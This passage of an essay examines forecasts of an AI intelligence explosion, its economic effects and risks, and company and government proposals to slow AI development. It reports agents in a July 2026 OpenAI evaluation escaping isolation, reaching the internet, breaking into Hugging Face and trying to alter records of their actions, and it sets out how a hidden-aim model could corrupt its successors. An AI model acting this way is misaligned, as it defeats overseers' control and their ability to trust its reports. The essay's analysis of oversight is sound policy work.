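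In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantifiable measures had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. They were grading their own forecasts, but they reported a shortfall, which makes bias in their favor less likely.

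The scenario's later prediction that AI would double the pace of algorithmic progress at the leading company by the end of 2026 looks better. A rough calculation from METR's October estimate for Anthropic gives a 2.2-fold gain in software research. The comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the scenario overstated the early acceleration.

Neither result tests the scenario's most controversial prediction, that AI research will become tens of times faster in 2027. The predictions tested so far mostly extend existing trends, and many people who reject an intelligence explosion could have made similar ones.

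### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Small changes in wording can move an answer by decades. AI Impacts respondents who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave 2042. Portfolio reports that those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be little or no later than the first. AI Impacts has found a similar gap in every round and cannot fully explain it, so any argument that relies on only one of these dates depends on how the question was worded.

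The sample is a smaller problem. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers for the latest round, and about 10% replied. People worried about AI might have been keener to answer, but the invitation did not mention risk. In 2023, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. Nobody has published the same check for the explosion question. Portfolio adds that the leading companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably under-represents their staff and misses many of the people who have seen automated research first-hand.

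Past forecasts give some reason to distrust late dates. Between 2016 and 2024, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task fell from 45 years away to 18, a drop of 27 years over an eight-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an older survey, found even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and the latest AI Impacts median falls within that range. Opinion has returned to the older estimate, but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

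Company leaders, by contrast, have erred by predicting advances too early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At the end of that year, AI systems still failed at many things most adults can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a forecast that runs to the end of 2027.

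These records all concern what AI can do. They don't show who is good at predicting whether AI progress will accelerate itself, because that question has never been resolved. Someone who foresaw the rise of coding agents deserves some trust when predicting the next generation of agents, but much less when estimating r.

The forecasts also represent few independent judgements. Several of the interviewed researchers, Alexander and the AI Futures Project all rely on METR's time horizons. A paper by Chan and colleagues, including Clark, also extrapolates from them to put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028. If the time horizons turned out to be misleading, most of the early dates would shift together.

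Many people who build AI take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and only a minority in the surveys confidently dismiss it. Experts also identify judgement and experimental compute as the likeliest obstacles. But their opinions cannot replace the missing measurements. Grace writes in the FAQ that there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and doubts that anyone else knows it.

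## Predicted effects and how fast the world would feel them

An AI company's systems could improve enormously within a year while most people's lives stay much the same. For their lives to change, someone has to use the better systems, the systems' work has to produce something new, and people and institutions then have to change what they do. The table shows these steps for a new medicine.

| Step | In the example | What could stall it |
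|---|---|---|
| More capable systems | AI becomes much better at biology | Progress stays within programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer |
| Use | Drug companies give it their research | The developer keeps its best system to itself, or customers and regulators don't trust it |
| New technology | It designs a drug that works | Experiments on cells, animals and people take as long as before |
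| Social change | Most patients get the drug | There are too few factories and doctors, or too little money |

Chan and colleagues accept most of these obstacles. They write that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time, but they still want governments to prepare urgently. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything.

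An intelligence explosion could bring its risks well before its benefits, because a cure has to go through all four steps, while some of the dangers skip most of them.

### Benefits brought forward

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring benefits years or decades sooner than AI would otherwise help deliver them. These include medical cures and factories that build products atom by atom, a technology nobody has yet made work.

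In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Human trials of a new drug often take six or seven years. At that pace, a ten-year timeline leaves three or four years to discover the drugs, and a five-year timeline is possible only if trials get much shorter.

Trials could get shorter if the drugs worked very well, because a treatment with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. But doctors would still have to wait to learn about side effects that appear after several years. Developing cures within ten years seems possible if almost everything goes right, but many patients may not have received them by then.

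Amodei also hopes for "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". This is harder to assess, because faster research doesn't obviously make democracy more likely, and Chan and colleagues give reasons to fear the opposite.

### Threats that move faster than defences

Chan and colleagues' first worry is that AI will create threats faster than society can respond. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person.

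The Covid-19 pandemic shows that faster vaccine design might save little time. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An AI system that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. An epidemic can spread widely in the remaining time, since one that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

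However, this comparison begins only after somebody has made the virus. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make it, so physical bottlenecks protect people until the virus exists and work against them afterwards.

Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, since both consist mostly of software. An AI system that finds a weakness can also help fix it. Chan and colleagues add that human procedures may still slow defenders, because an organisation has to test a patch and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

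The order in which abilities arrive matters too. If AI systems can help to make biological weapons before developers have good safeguards against misuse, everyone is exposed in the meantime. Ord argues that when models improve gradually, people see the harm that moderately powerful systems do and can prepare for stronger ones. If three years of progress came in three months, the first serious incident might involve a system far more powerful than any they had dealt with before.

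### Flaws that pass to the next generation

Automated research could also weaken human oversight. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice a problem and gradually lose the expertise to fix it. They could use AI systems to check other AI systems, but Chan and colleagues say nobody can yet do this reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

The worst case is a flawed system that shapes its successors. Suppose an AI system writes the training problems for the next model and the program that scores its answers. If the system has a hidden aim, it could write both to teach the next model the same aim. That model would then help train the one after it. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt all later ones.

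Suppose each generation of AI has a 2% chance of picking up a flaw that nobody notices and that all later generations inherit. After ten generations, the chance of a flawed system is about 18%, whether they take ten years or ten months. Speed raises the risk only if it leaves people less time to check each generation, which seems likely. If hurried checks doubled the chance per generation to 4%, the total would rise to about a third.

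Chan and colleagues illustrate the loss of oversight with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

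The incident is good evidence that today's agents can escape a test environment and coordinate against their operator's intentions, but not that agents pass flaws on to their successors, since these agents weren't building one. It wasn't an isolated case. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As far as anyone knows, most of these incidents did no real-world harm.

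Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a group of agents like the one in the July incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that the July incident did very little economic damage. His forecast depends on how quickly such agents improve and on whether companies tighten their controls in the meantime, which they have strong reasons to do.

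### When a small lead becomes a large one

The third danger Chan and colleagues describe is that an intelligence explosion could remove the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. These checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-plan everyone else.

Faster AI progress could widen the capability gap between developers even if the time lag between them stayed the same. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If everyone progressed ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal forty months of progress at today's pace, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT.

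A state might use such a lead to gain a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, where new software can become a weapon without a new factory. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first, so even the prospect of an intelligence explosion could be dangerous. Within a country, a few people with secret access to the strongest systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

In the longer run, governments might automate their own work. Today, people who try to seize power need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers refused to attack the parliament building. An AI system that did the work of soldiers and officials might obey any order from whoever controlled it.

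These dangers are plausible, but a lead in AI research does not immediately bring more power. Outside cyberspace, an army still needs to build weapons, and rivals can copy new methods before anyone has used them. Chan and colleagues add that better AI could make the world more stable if it mostly helped defenders.

### Could the economy explode too?

Economists who study explosive growth usually define it as growth of around 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that rate, world output would double in less than three years and grow almost fourteenfold in a decade. The models described earlier can produce such growth when machines replace workers in nearly all tasks.

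Charles Jones, whose equation most of the explosion models use, is one of the best-known critics of this prediction. With Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, he argued that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth. A restaurant with unlimited free ingredients still needs cooks and tables. As the improved parts of the economy become cheap, people spend more of their income on the parts that improve slowly, which increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

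The table shows how strong this effect can be if AI starts to do some share of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts over ten years, nothing else improves, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Each cell gives output as a multiple of its starting level, followed by the growth rate that would produce it.

| Share of tasks that AI takes over | If the replaced workers stop working | If they all move to the remaining tasks |
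|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 (1% a year) | 1.2 (2% a year) |
| 30% | 1.4 (4% a year) | 2 (7% a year) |
| 50% | 2 (7% a year) | 4 (15% a year) |
| 90% | 10 (26% a year) | 100 (58% a year) |

On these assumptions, growth of 30% a year would require AI to take over between 73% and 93% of all tasks within a decade. Software alone could hardly take over that many. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. If AI took over that share of tasks and every replaced worker found another job, the economy would grow by about 13% a year, which would be extraordinary but less than half the explosive rate.

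It would also be very disruptive, because the larger gains in the table depend on nearly half the workforce changing jobs in ten years. Chan and colleagues list labour market disruption among the risks that an explosion would bring forward.

Jones's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that an explosion in AI software would quickly cause one in the economy. The objection is weaker once robots can do most physical work, since few slow tasks would then remain, but companies would need years to build those robots. People may also accept substitutes for slow services, such as asking an AI system a medical question instead of visiting a clinic, and easier substitution would raise every figure in the table.

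### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can control and expect its effects to arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

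"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them, which all happen at different speeds. Adoption is slow because people, companies and laws have to change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. The paper gives the example of factories, which took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor until they also redesigned the building and the way people worked in it.

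Current evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cited had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment. Yet AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic in less than a year and a half. An AI company knows the technology, owns the computers and needs nobody's permission, so adoption should be fastest there. AI companies are also the only places where adoption has to be fast for an intelligence explosion to begin. The argument therefore applies much more to the effects of an explosion than to whether one happens.

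Slow adoption would delay some effects more than others. An attack over the internet uses computers and networks that already exist, and the victim doesn't have to adopt anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an evaluation at OpenAI, so no customer had to buy a product first. A struggle for power doesn't depend on widespread use either. If one army, government or company uses AI to gain an advantage, slow adoption by everyone else only increases its lead.

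Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and that society should strengthen its existing protections, such as secure software and good public health systems. They also distinguish an AI system's abilities from the power people give it. A very capable system can do little harm if it cannot move money or run programs without approval. This is good advice, but it works only if people withhold that power, and AI companies are giving their agents increasing freedom because the agents are less useful without it.

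### Reporting, inspectors and speed limits

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. An intelligence explosion that lasted a year could be over before a legislature finished its first bill in response. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance and use them when evidence shows they are needed.

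AI companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone outside has seen them. Existing reporting laws either cover this use poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report how much research AI does, how fast models improve, and incidents involving internal systems.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan with the same problem, under which the government would vet leading models before their wide release. A company could use an unreleased model for months to build its successor, and the check would then come too late to prevent an explosion.

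Auditors who work inside the company would see more. Chan and colleagues cite the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for such supervision. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic under a voluntary version, whose main weakness was that Anthropic removed much of the most important evidence from the published report. A law could let auditors give such evidence to a government in confidence.

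Governments could also limit the pace of improvement. Chan and colleagues' options include a speed limit on capabilities and a way to shut down risky experiments. Ord adds enforced pauses at particular levels of ability and bans on some forms of self-improvement. But a speed limit requires a reliable way to measure speed. METR's reasonable estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could be well over the limit or under it depending on the calculation.

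Limits in one country would not bind its rivals. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that self-improvement without people was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Scientific American reports that Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying such agreements before they need them, and to share information about incidents so that no country mistakes an accident for an attack.

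Other preparations would be useful even without an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest better medical defences against engineered diseases, emergency plans for sudden unemployment or a loss of control, and safeguards to keep governments' AI systems within the law. Some of these measures take years to put in place, so there is good reason to start while the evidence is still uncertain.

### The calls to slow down

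In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

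Leaders of rival companies supported Amodei, but governments did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

He went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model until at least January, although no security incident had forced it to. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic also began an experimental rule that its researchers must wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the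 capabilities of later models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asks for a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. OpenAI published its own proposal later the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The table compares the two proposals, using accounts from Diario TI (*OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*) and UA.News (*OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, in Chinese).

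| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government, by law | AI companies, by agreement |
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor | A cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which rises as safety methods improve |
| How to set thresholds | A regulator chooses them | Perplexity, combined with other tests |
| Enforcement | Public agencies or licensed auditors could block a model | Not specified |

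The waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If better AI cut the generation to one month, the 14-day wait would make it almost 50% longer, and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop much more as generations get shorter.

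UA.News reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But the rod in Fermi's reactor changed how many neutrons each round passed on to the next, while a waiting period only lengthens each round, as the late neutrons did.

Two weeks is still a weak restraint. During the wait, the company's previous model can continue the research, and engineers can improve the code that runs existing models. A company could also avoid a legal wait by making many small improvements, none of which produces a model that counts as much more capable. Amodei would let regulators lengthen the wait, but its effect would still depend on how they defined "much more capable".

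OpenAI's cap relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A cap on each model's intelligence also wouldn't limit how many copies a company runs or how fast they think, so what Ord calls a labour explosion could continue.

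### The case against slowing

The most serious drawback of a slowdown is that AI's benefits come later. If AI brought forward the cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, a year's delay could lead to up to a million more deaths. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

How much a delay harms patients depends on what is holding up the cure. If they are mostly waiting for trials and factories, six weeks without a new model will hardly matter. Anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly to dismiss the dangers of an explosion should therefore also expect a short pause to do little harm. A pause would do the most harm if AI would change medicine quickly, but in that case some of its dangers would also be more likely to arrive quickly.

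Competition is another objection to slowing down. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest systems first. OpenAI says its own pause in September, after a model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, significantly hurt its competitive position. A company that slows down on its own initiative can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

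Powers to slow AI could also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few developers because this concentrates power in those few. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that protects it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this accusation unconvincing. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, and that they lose influence once an issue becomes politically important. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to define the boundary, so smaller developers can't yet know whether the law would apply to them.

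People on both sides of the debate over an AI slowdown have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and his company sells the chips that new models need. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that AI companies might welcome one, because each new model costs more to train and investors want profits sooner. These motives are a reason to examine both arguments carefully, but they don't show which is right.

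Some critics think the companies are doing far too little. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown was genuine. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the industry in the hope that others will copy its safety practices. Rivals copy its speed as well, and he considers the safety practices woefully inadequate.

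Anthropic has since partly answered its critics. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. But smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, and an extension would test its sincerity far more than the first six weeks.
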